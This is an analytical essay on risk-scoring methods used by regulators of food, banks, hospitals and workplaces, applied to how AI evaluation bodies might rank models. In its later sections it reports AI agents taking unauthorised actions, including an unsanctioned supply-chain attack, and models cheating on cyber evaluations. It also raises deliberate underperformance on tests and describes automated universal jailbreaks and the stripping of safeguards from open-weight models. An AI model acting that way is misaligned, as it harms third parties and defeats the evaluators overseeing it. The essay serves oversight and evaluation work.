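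A firm's ARROW result determined how much attention it got, but not through a table of inspection intervals like the one for food. Size was the main factor. HSBC had a team of eight FSA supervisors. The 1,000 largest firms each had a dedicated supervisor, while smaller ones dealt with the FSA mainly by letter and through a call centre. A computer checked small firms' returns against 24 criteria and raised an alert if something looked wrong.

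At the National Audit Office's request, the FSA compared the hours its staff had logged on each firm with the firm's risk rating and found a fairly strong correlation. This is better evidence that staff followed the ratings than that the ratings were right, though the auditors took it as a sign that the FSA was allocating its resources effectively. Northern Rock, a bank under ARROW supervision, collapsed five months after the auditors reported. Only 46% of the FSA supervisors surveyed thought that resources usually went to the key risks, and another 46% said "sometimes".

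### One European rule and four different scores

In the mid-2000s, EU law began requiring food inspections to be risk-based. It listed four things that inspectorates had to consider: the hazard of the food or process, the business's record, the reliability of its own checks, and any other sign of non-compliance. It set no method for combining them. Borraz and colleagues interviewed inspectors and officials in four countries and found that each country had built a different score.

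| Country | Method | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| England | Adds seven factors | Hazard, then management and compliance |
| Germany | Adds a long list of factors, up to 200 points | Hazard (120 points), then compliance (80) |
| France | Multiplies four factors | Hazard and volume of production |
| Netherlands (until it dropped the method) | Sorts businesses into colours by recent violations | Compliance only |

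The French formula multiplies a hazard score of 10 to 40 by production volume (1 to 4), the sensitivity of the consumers (1 or 2) and past compliance (1 to 4, where 4 is worst). Borraz and colleagues compare two high-hazard businesses. One produces large volumes for sensitive consumers and has a perfect record, so it scores 40 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 320. The other has the worst possible record but is small and serves ordinary customers, so it scores 40 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 160. French inspectors would visit the first business more often. Under the English points system, with nothing added for processing or contamination, the first business scores 77 and the second scores 95, so English inspectors would visit the second more often.

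French inspectors also told the researchers that they rarely gave the best or worst compliance grade. If nearly everyone gets one of the two middle grades, compliance can change the result by a factor of only 1.5, although the formula allows a factor of 4. The real weight of a criterion therefore depends on how inspectors use the scale as well as on the values assigned to its grades.

The Dutch inspectorate ignored hazard because it reasoned that a business that follows the rules poses no risk, however dangerous its ingredients. It coloured a business white if it had not visited for two years, and white businesses were supposed to get an urgent inspection. But inspections fell by about a quarter between 2010 and 2017, and by 2020 more than half of all businesses were white. By then the inspectorate had stopped setting priorities mainly by colour. It now studies whole food chains, and inspectors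 rely partly on what one called "gut feeling" to choose individual businesses.

Borraz and colleagues found no scientific consensus on how to weigh these factors. They attribute the differences between countries mainly to law and the organisation of business. The constitutional principle of equal treatment made French inspectors reluctant to score anything as subjective as confidence in management. German companies can challenge inspections in court, so German inspectors wanted a long list of precise criteria to defend themselves with. The Dutch trusted industry's own certification schemes. EU auditors complained that some countries inspected less often than their formulas required, but rarely objected to the formulas.

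AI evaluation bodies will probably diverge in the same way. The EU AI Office has to justify its demands in law, so it has reason to prefer criteria that a court would accept, while the UK institute can rely on its experts' judgement. Two bodies could rank the same models differently without either being wrong, so they should publish the weights they give each criterion to let others see why. Transparency is also the best reason for a body that evaluates only 15 models a year to use a formula, because written scores would let a developer, a minister or a successor see which judgement put a model at the top.

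### What could go into a score for AI models

A natural way to start estimating a model's impact is to look at its measured capability. A body can begin with public benchmark results and replace them with its own as it gets them. Models are often much stronger in one field than another, so it makes sense to grade each field separately and use the highest grade as the model's overall impact. An average would understate the impact of a biology tool that can't write computer code.

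The number of users matters for some harms and not others. Bad medical advice does far more damage from a model with 100 million users than from one with a thousand, but a single competent group might be enough to make a weapon with a model's help. A body that used size as its main measure of impact, as the FSA did, would overlook the second kind of harm.

Safeguards belong in the probability part of the score. Evaluation bodies could grade them by the hours of expert effort the UK institute needs to break them, much as OPRA based its emissions grades on an index. Each grade would represent a fixed multiple of the one before.

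How a model is released should affect how much its safeguards count. Anyone with modest skills can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so good safeguards should earn it little or no credit. A simple sum would subtract the same number of points for good safeguards whether or not users can remove them, so the body needs an explicit rule to ignore the safeguards grade when the weights are public. Open release also raises the potential impact, because the developer can't withdraw the model after finding a problem.

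Incident records are the most misleading input. The agency's own inspectors found most of the breaches counted in OPRA, whereas most of what outsiders know about the misuse of AI models comes from developers that looked for it and chose to disclose it. If each disclosed incident adds points, a developer can lower its risk score by looking less hard. A body could instead score how quickly the developer reported an incident and whether it fixed the cause. It should also stop counting old incidents, as OPRA did with enforcement notices after one to three years.

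The last input is the quality of the developer's safety framework, the document describing how the company will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

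Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject explains only part of the shortfall. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. None published estimates of the probability or severity of the risks it had identified, so an evaluation body has to make its own.

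These grades are useful but are weak evidence of how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues graded the commitments in the documents, without checking whether the promised processes are good or whether the company follows them. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing them. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in their grading, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers things like published safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

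Developers also revise their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had graded. Some developers have no framework to grade. Six companies that promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made the promise. An evaluation body could reasonably sort developers into three broad groups by framework quality and use the grouping to adjust a model's probability by at most one step. It should treat a missing framework as missing information and ask the developer for its internal procedures.

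### Six invented models

The following example is invented, and its six models don't represent real ones. For each model, an evaluation body grades the impact and the probability of serious harm from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two grades.

| Model | Impact | Probability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well-tested flagship | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| B: poorly documented flagship | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
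| C: open-weight model near the frontier | 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| D: internal-only model | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| E: narrow biology tool | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| F: small firm's modified model | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

A and B are about equally capable, but B's developer has published little about its safeguards, so B gets a higher probability. C is slightly less capable, but its safeguards are easy to remove. D is as capable as the flagships but gets a grade of 2 because only its developer's employees can use it. E could do serious harm in expert hands, but few people have the skill. F is widely available and careless, but it isn't very capable.

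The problem with this table is that it multiplies ordinal grades, which give the order of things but not the distance between them. A grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The body could have numbered its impact grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 without changing their order. A would then score 18 and overtake C, even though the information about both was the same.

The error can be large. Suppose that each step in impact really means ten times as much harm, from 1 unit at grade 1 to 10,000 at grade 5, and that probability doubles with each step, from 1% to 16%. Multiplying the real quantities gives the expected harm:

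| Model | Score | Expected harm (units) |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 800 |
| C | 16 | 80 |
| A | 15 | 400 |
| D | 10 | 200 |
| F | 6 | 0.4 |
| E | 4 | 10 |

C drops from second place to fourth, and D moves up to third. E is 25 times as dangerous as F, but F ranks above it in the table of scores.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the general case against such scores in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with impact along one side and probability along the other, and the scores above are the numbers in its cells. Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one and give the same rating to risks of very different size. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. They can then be "worse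 than useless", meaning that choosing at random would do better. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since the most severe harms people worry about have not happened yet.

Adding the grades doesn't solve the problem, because adding also requires an assumption about the size of each step between grades. It is better to define each grade by a quantity, such as a range of deaths or financial losses, and calculate with the quantities. For AI these will be rough guesses, but other people can at least dispute them. Rough scores are more reliable at the extremes than in the middle. B comes first by both methods above, and E and F take the last two places, but the order of E and F depends on the scale, as does the order of A, C and D.

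Even a perfect scale would leave the uncertainty about D. The body gave it a probability of 2, but no outsider has tested the model or seen how its developer controls access to it. Suppose the evidence fits any grade from 1 to 4:

| D's probability | D's score | D's rank among the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Fifth |
| 2 | 10 | Fourth |
| 3 | 15 | Joint third |
| 4 | 20 | Joint first |

D's rank then depends on the body's rule for missing information. If the body assumes the best, as the Environment Agency did with uninspected sites, D comes fifth. If it uses the middle grade, as the Kosovan manual describes, D is joint third. Under the Dutch system, D would have no score and would be due for an urgent visit. With the expected-harm figures, D never falls below third, because its potential impact is high. The body should therefore record D's score as "5 to 20, best guess 10". A 10 alone would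 look as reliable as A's 15, which is based on extensive testing.

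## How accurate risk scores are

A sensible formula can still rank the wrong cases first. Regulators can test a formula by comparing its scores with what inspectors later find, but the comparison is fair only if inspectors also visit places with low scores. Regulators seldom arrange this, because the scores are meant to spare them those visits. For a few years, England's hospital regulator inspected hospitals with low scores as well.

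### A hospital score that failed

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) has about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers of health and social care. In 2013 it introduced a scoring tool called Intelligent Monitoring for NHS trusts, the public bodies that each run one or more hospitals. The tool used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistleblowers' reports. On each indicator a trust got 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The CQC then divided the trust's total by the maximum possible. Trusts at 7% or more went into band 1, the riskiest, and those under 2.5% into band 6.

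The CQC had also promised to send a large team of specialists to every trust, whatever its score, and rate it as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. This allowed an unusually fair test of the scores. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) paired the ratings from 103 inspections of 90 trusts with the last score published before the inspectors arrived, on average 11 weeks earlier. The table counts "requires improvement" and "inadequate" as poor.

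| Score before the inspection | Good or outstanding | Poor | Share poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Trusts with low risk scores were slightly more likely to be poor. The tool classified 49 of the 103 trusts correctly, or 48%. Calling every trust poor would have been correct 80% of the time.

The tool did somewhat better at picking out the 13 inadequate trusts. Six of them were among the 27 trusts in band 1, and seven were among the other 76. If the CQC had picked 27 trusts at random, it could have expected to find three or four inadequate ones. Griffiths and colleagues put the accuracy of this version at 73%, well above the earlier 48%, but a rule that never called any trust inadequate would have scored 87%. When bad cases are rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how many good cases there are. It is more useful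 to know what share of the bad cases a score catches and how many inspections it takes to find each one.

Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the CQC could not use the tool to set priorities. They are clearly right about the broad category of poor trusts. For the worst trusts, 13 cases are too few to tell whether the tool gave a weak signal or none. The researchers also acknowledge that the CQC may have used tips to bring some inspections forward and delay others, which could have made the tool look worse or better than it was.

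The regulator had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from a much smaller sample. After 18 inspections, its chief inspector of hospitals, Mike Richards, said the tool was "a good indicator of where problems are likely to be", though he added that the pattern was not universal (Digital Health, *CQC updates trust risk ratings*). The UK AI institute's staff will have a sample no larger than that in a typical year.

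### Better weights and better data

Equal weighting may have made the scores less accurate. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) points out that the share of staff vaccinated against flu counted for as much as the number of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Most of the data also described whole trusts, so good results elsewhere could hide a dangerous ward. And many indicators compared trusts with one another. A trust with very long waiting lists would look fine if the lists were longer everywhere else.

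*Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better weights would help. By then the CQC had inspected all 156 acute hospital trusts, and 120 of them had complete data on 57 useful indicators. A regression, which finds the weights that best fit past results, gave the right rating for 72% of these trusts, but it was tested on the same trusts used to fit the weights. Allen and colleagues then fitted weights to the first half of the inspections and used them to predict the second half. The model gave the right rating for 100% of the first group and 24% of the second, one percentage point better than chance.

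This is overfitting. The regression had nearly as many weights to adjust as trusts to learn from, so it could reproduce every past rating without finding any pattern that would hold for the next trust. Some weights made no sense, because they raised a trust's predicted rating when it showed a sign of danger. The test was a little harsh, since the CQC had inspected most of the good and outstanding trusts late, which made the second half unlike the first. Machine-learning methods did no better. An AI evaluation body would have even fewer cases, so it should choose a handful of criteria in advance and test its score only on models that weren't used to set the weights.

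Changing the data helped more than changing the weights. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) averaged patients' star ratings from an NHS website and Facebook over the previous 90 days, along with ratings derived from tweets, without fitting any weights to inspection results. Of 262 hospital inspection ratings, 72% were poor, compared with 87.5% (70 of 80) among the hospitals with the worst feedback. Those 80 included 14 of the 30 inadequate hospitals, which is more than the nine or so that a random draw would have caught, but still less than half.

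In response to the criticism, the CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring and examined which indicators, alone and in combination, were most strongly related to its ratings, according to *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, an account by UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

### Two more successful predictions

Pollution inspectors in the United States may have more to gain from prediction. In *Machine learning for environmental monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks trained a model on past Clean Water Act inspections to predict which facilities would fail an inspection. They calculated that the same number of inspectors would find more than seven times as many violations if they went to the facilities with the highest predicted risk.

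No real agency could reallocate its inspectors so freely. States have their own inspection budgets, and a facility that knows it will never be inspected has less reason to follow the rules. When Hino, Benami and Brooks kept each state's budget separate and gave every facility some minimum chance of inspection, the gain fell to about twice as many failures detected. Most inspectorates would still welcome that improvement at no extra cost. But both figures are calculations from past data, and the model was trained only on facilities that inspectors had chosen to visit. It also predicted failed inspections, and those failures can reflect very different amounts of harm.

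Chicago tested a model that predicted which food businesses would have a critical violation, the kind most likely to make customers ill. The city has about 15,000 food businesses and around three dozen inspectors. The model used facts such as past violations, time since the last inspection, nearby burglaries and the weather. For two months in 2014, inspectors visited businesses in their usual order while analysts worked out the order its predictions would have given. Inspectors found 55% of the critical violations in the first half of the period, and would have found 69% if they had followed the model's order. On average, they would have found each violation about a week earlier. The analysts knew the true result for every business in the comparison because inspectors visited them all.

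The city published its code and data, so outsiders could examine where this accuracy came from. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) found that some of the strongest predictors described the inspector, because the model grouped inspectors by how often they had reported critical violations. The model was therefore partly predicting who would report a violation rather than which kitchen was dirty. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh et al., 2022) found that the model's benefits varied with the inspector, and therefore between parts of the city. A strict inspector's restaurants could be inspected earlier than equally dirty restaurants with a lenient inspector.

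AI testers differ in the same way. If one team is better than another at breaking safeguards, the models it tests will look worse. A risk score trained on the results will then rate those models as riskier, so they will get more scrutiny. An evaluation body can reduce the problem by having two teams test some of the same models and by recording which team produced each result.

### Northern Rock

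Restaurants and hospitals are eventually inspected again, but at Northern Rock, a British bank, a favourable assessment reduced the scrutiny that could have shown the assessment was wrong. The bank grew quickly by making mortgage loans. It raised much of its money by borrowing in financial markets and selling bonds backed by its mortgages, while most similar banks relied more on retail deposits. In 2006, these deposits funded only about 12% of Northern Rock's growth.

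When those markets seized up in August 2007, the bank could not replace its funding. Savers queued to withdraw their money between 14 and 17 September. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls this the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The committee, made up of MPs, put most of the blame on the bank's directors but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The government nationalised the bank the following February. At the time, the bank had assets of just over £100 billion and owed more than £25 billion in emergency loans, according to the National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012).

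The FSA asked its internal auditors to find out what had gone wrong with Northern Rock, which it had treated as a high-impact firm under its ARROW system. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* recounts the audit's finding that in February 2006 a review panel decided the bank merited the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between full reviews from two years to three. The next was due in early 2009. The longer gap was more a symptom than a cause, because a two-year cycle would also have brought the reviewers back five months too late.

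The FSA did not require supervisors to give the panel any developed financial analysis, and Northern Rock's supervisors gave it none. The auditors thought that such an analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, narrow margins and reliance on markets for funding. The panel marked few issues for continuing attention, and one of them was the finance director's retirement.

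Supervision between reviews could have made up for this, but there was hardly any. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that supervisors held no "close and continuous" meetings with the bank in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007 before the crisis, of which five took place on a single day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 in the same part of 2007. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, a plan for reducing the risks that supervisors had identified. Until February 2007, the teams responsible for the bank mainly supervised insurers. Three successive heads of department oversaw it, and The CFO notes that none of them met its senior managers.

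The supervisors apparently did not realise that "close and continuous" supervision included reassessing the bank's risks as new issues arose, and the FSA had no trigger that would have forced them to. The February 2006 rating therefore remained in place while the bank expanded and the markets it depended on got worse.

The auditors concluded that the FSA had a sound framework and had applied it badly. The FSA said in a press release, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, that Northern Rock's supervision was "at the extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms the auditors reviewed. The board added that acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. The framework was also at fault, because the rule that let a panel rate a bank without a proper financial analysis applied to every firm, though the missing meetings and records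 do look like failures by one team. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that the FSA's leaders admitted to MPs that some aspects of their supervision had been "inadequate".

An AI developer's equivalent of wholesale funding could be letting its models run for days without supervision, or using them to secure its own systems. A risk score based only on benchmark results and published policies would not change if the developer did either.

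### What inspection records leave out

Northern Rock's failure was public, but most mistakes about places with low risk scores stay hidden, because an inspectorate only learns the true state of the places it inspects. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the true result for a case.

Suppose an inspectorate oversees 1,000 sites. It inspects the 100 with the highest scores and finds serious faults at 30 of them. The table shows two situations consistent with that record.

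| | Faulty sites among the 100 inspected | Faulty sites among the 900 not inspected | Share of faulty sites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good score | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Useless score | 30 | 270 | 10% |

In the first row, an inspected site is 15 times as likely to be faulty as an uninspected one, so the score is excellent. In the second, 30% of sites are faulty in both groups, so the score works no better than choosing sites at random. The inspectorate's records would look the same in both situations, so it can tell them apart only by visiting some of the 900 uninspected sites, ideally chosen at random. In fifty such visits, it would find about one faulty site in the first situation and about 15 in the second.

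The problem gets worse when inspection findings feed into the next score. Suppose 20% of restaurants are dirty in each of two districts, and inspectors make 80 visits to the first and 20 to the second. They find 16 dirty restaurants in the first district and four in the second. If the new score counts past findings, the first district looks four times as bad and gets 80 of the next 100 visits, which turn up another 16 dirty restaurants. The data seem to confirm the score every year, even though the districts are equally dirty.

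Using rates instead of counts fixes this example, since both districts then show 20%, but it doesn't help when there are very few visits. If inspectors make only five visits in a district where a fifth of restaurants are dirty, they have about a one in three chance of finding no dirty ones. If they then stop visiting because the district's score is low, they won't learn that the result was luck.

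Real records have the same weakness. The Environment Agency gave unvisited waste sites its best compliance grade, so a model trained on those grades would learn that unvisited sites are clean. *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings*, which covers 2014 to 2024, found that "outstanding" ratings were on average almost five years old and "inadequate" ones about a year old. Returning quickly to bad hospitals makes sense, but a risk score built from those ratings would rest on recent evidence about the bad hospitals and old evidence about the good ones.

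For AI, which labels are missing has little to do with risk. Evaluation bodies know most about open-weight models and models from developers that grant access, and least about models that developers keep for internal use. A score trained on past evaluations will therefore be most reliable for the developers that cooperate most, and a developer that has never let testers in will have no bad findings against it.

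### When risk-based regulation can work

Beaussier and colleagues wanted to know why hospital regulators kept failing at this despite having perhaps the most comprehensive performance data of any regulated sector. They studied policy documents and interviewed 15 senior officials, regulators and politicians. From the failures they drew four preconditions for risk-based regulation:

- The regulator has clear goals, and people can agree in advance on the trade-offs between them.
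- It can reliably assess how likely the bad outcomes are and how much harm they would do.
- It has a range of enforcement tools that it can use effectively as the risk rises.
- Politicians will tolerate a failure that everyone had agreed in advance was an acceptable risk.

English hospital regulation met few of these. The government redefined quality four times in about 20 years. After hospital infections made headlines in the mid-2000s, ministers promised £50 million to deep-clean every ward, although experts thought bed occupancy mattered more. Even correct warnings could be ignored. A senior civil servant told the researchers that earlier reports had identified the problems at Mid-Staffordshire, a trust notorious for serious failures of care, "but nobody really reacted".

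AI evaluation bodies are better placed on the first condition, because "Can this model help a novice make a virus?" is a much clearer question than "Is this a good hospital?", even if nobody has agreed how much of that help is acceptable. Their enforcement powers are weaker, and outside the EU most can do little more than tell the developer, the government or the public what they find. Political tolerance for missed risks is largely untested. Ministers might forgive an institute for overlooking a model that helped with fraud, but they are very unlikely to accept a low risk score as an excuse for overlooking one that helped with a biological attack.

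The second condition is the hardest to meet for rare events, even with a good score. Suppose two of 200 models are dangerous, and a score flags both along with a tenth of the safe ones. About 20 of the 22 flagged models are then harmless. Beaussier and colleagues make the same point about psychiatric assessments of violence, where false alarms would greatly outnumber correct warnings even if the assessments were much better than they are. Psychiatrists who act on a false alarm may lock up a harmless person, whereas an evaluation body loses some weeks of testing. An evaluation body can therefore accept many false alarms when it chooses what to examine, as long as nobody treats a high score as proof of danger.

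### What can stand in for catastrophes

A hospital regulator can compare its scores with hundreds of ratings, but an AI evaluation body has no comparable record of catastrophes. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that forecasters of AI capabilities could earn trust through a good track record, but that none exists yet and there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous. An evaluation body cannot safely wait for such evidence, but it can check parts of its score against more frequent events.

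An evaluation body can check its risk scores most conveniently against its own deeper tests. It scores models from public information, tests some of them thoroughly and sees whether those with high risk scores did worse. This works only if the tested group includes some models with low scores. Even then, one year's results could provide good evidence for a nearly perfect scoring method, but they could not distinguish a decent one from luck. Suppose that a body tests 15 models and finds that three are seriously dangerous. A method that ranked the models at random would put at least two of those three in its top five about 24% of the time, and all three about 2% of the time.

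The body can learn faster by making several specific predictions about each model. Before testing, its staff could write down, for example, a 70% chance that the model will complete a particular simulated attack and a 20% chance that two experts will need more than 40 hours to break its safeguards. Ten predictions for each of 15 models a year would give 150 results. If only half of the events given a 70% chance happened, the staff would know that they were overestimating. Because the results for one model are related, 150 predictions provide less information than 150 independent ones would, but far more than 15. Bodies in different countries could also pool their records.

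Incidents provide a second check on risk scores. During a routine cyber test in 2026, the UK institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or services it relies on). After an event like this, the institute can check how it had scored the model for that kind of behaviour. One surprise doesn't show that a score is bad, since events with a 5% probability sometimes happen. But if most incidents involve models with low scores, or kinds of harm that the scores don't cover, the evaluation body should change how it scores models.

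Discoveries after release can test the assumptions behind a score. If a body has given a model credit for strong safeguards and outsiders break them within a week, its estimate was wrong. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many requests) against the best-defended systems. A body could check how many of its safeguard grades were still accurate after that discovery. Open-weight models allow a similar check on capability estimates. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A body that still assumed the older gap would underestimate the capabilities of new open models.

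These checks cover capabilities, safeguards and behaviour, but they don't show whether the body has correctly estimated how likely someone is to use a model to cause mass casualties, so that part of the score remains a judgement.

### How test results depend on compute

Checking a risk score against later tests assumes that those tests are accurate. An AI agent's test result depends partly on how much compute it can use on a task, which standard evaluations limit. AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that raising these limits changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can complete and how fast the frontier seems to advance. Earlier that year, AISI and the AI security company Irregular found that recent models solve more cyber tasks when they can use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

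OpenAI's o3 was an early example of how a model's score can depend on compute. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test, reported in December 2024 that o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The extra compute moved o3 from well below the test's 85% target to above it.

A low budget limit can also lead evaluators to rank models in the wrong order. For example, one model might solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks on a small budget and 45% on a budget ten times larger, while another solves 30% and then 60%. An evaluator that uses only the small budget will rank the first model as more dangerous, even though the second would be more useful to a criminal group or government that can pay for the larger budget.

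A result under a compute limit therefore shows the least that a model can do, and the body should record the limit next to it. Otherwise, if a later test gives a higher score, nobody will know whether the first score was wrong, the model had changed or the second team used more compute. Barnett and Thiergart warn that tests may also miss an ability because evaluators don't know the best techniques for bringing it out, or because the model deliberately underperforms. They think evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate testing for human misuse, because evaluators can give themselves better access than the public has. But they see no current way to justify that claim for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative.

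Test results can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, its result overstates its hacking ability. The cheating is still worth recording because it is evidence of how the model behaves.

### How far to trust developers' assessments

Developers can run longer tests than outsiders and see far more of their own systems, so a score could rely on their conclusions where independent results are missing. METR examined one such conclusion in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend.

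METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, though METR's reasons were different. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

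An evaluation body that had only the public report would probably have given Anthropic too much credit for monitoring. Its grade would still have been about right, but for a reason that will stop applying as the models improve. If the body records only "low risk", the grade could stay in place after its justification has gone, as Northern Rock's did. Recording "low risk because the model cannot yet do this" lets staff know to reassess the grade after the next large gain in capability.

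This is one review of one developer, and METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning in such detail only because the company let METR see it. Other developers' assessments may be better or worse. A body that lowered Anthropic's standing because of the review, but not that of unreviewed developers, would repeat the selective labels mistake and give companies a reason to refuse the next request.

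## Choosing cases where scrutiny would change the outcome

Even with a perfectly accurate risk score, an evaluation body would not know where its scrutiny would prevent the most harm. Scrutinizing the riskiest model may prevent little harm if nobody can withdraw or improve it, or if the developer has already found its faults and is fixing them. In Black and Baldwin's example of two invented companies, the same enforcement removed three times as much risk at the less risky company.

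Inspectorates can also mistake finding faults for preventing harm. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) describes how the US tax authority audits many low-income people who claim a tax credit, because their errors are easy to prove. Suppose it instead audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, found nothing wrong with nine and collected $500,000 from the tenth. Its success rate would look poor, but it would probably raise far more money. An evaluation body that judged itself by the number of safeguards it broke would make the same mistake. The UK institute's success rate on that measure is already 100%, because it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

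### Workplace inspections in the United States

The best evidence on the effect of scrutiny comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which OSHA chose many of its targets by lottery.

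Each year, OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their list, so they entered the number they could manage and OSHA's software picked that many at random. The workplaces it did not pick make a fair comparison group. The study covers about 16,000 list entries from 2001 to 2010, of which the software picked about 7,000.

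OSHA inspectors arrived unannounced, searched the site for hazards and discussed them with the managers. If they found violations, OSHA typically imposed a fine. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker off the job for a day or more) over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

Four years after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces that the software had picked and 28% of the others. Johnson and colleagues found that being picked reduced serious injuries by between 3% and 4%, and they estimate that an actual inspection reduced them by 9%. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, is more cautious. Its *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, which found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, or 4%. The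 foundation called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" because it fell just short of statistical significance. It also described the 4% figure as conservative because the figure is not adjusted for inspections in the comparison group.

Inspections look worthwhile on either estimate. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, and the researchers valued the 2.4 injuries it prevented at about $125,000, or roughly 35 times the cost. At the same value per injury, preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about $42,000, more than 12 times the cost.

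The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently. Conversable Economist quotes the results:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (the actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
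| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the simplest change, looking at four years of injuries instead of one. A single bad year may be bad luck, and an inspector can fix little at a workplace that has already recovered. Part of the gain probably comes from counting total injuries instead of injuries per worker, because the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries at a large workplace.

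Choosing workplaces by the predicted effect of an inspection, which is what OSHA should care about in theory, was hardly better than choosing them by predicted injuries. In one check, using only the 2007 to 2010 lists, it was slightly worse. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at each one, depending on the data used to fit the model, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted effect. These differences are well within the margin of error.

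One likely reason is that injuries are much easier to predict than the effects of inspections. Johnson and colleagues could compare their injury predictions with what later happened at workplaces that nobody inspected, and the predictions explained about 70% of the variation. They could not check predicted effects this way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. Effects also tend to be larger where there are more injuries. If an inspection prevents roughly the same share of injuries everywhere, it prevents the most at workplaces that have the most.

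OSHA never tried these alternative rules, and the estimates depend on the method. Johnson and colleagues estimated the gain from targeting by effect at 66% in an earlier version of the study and 120% in the published version.

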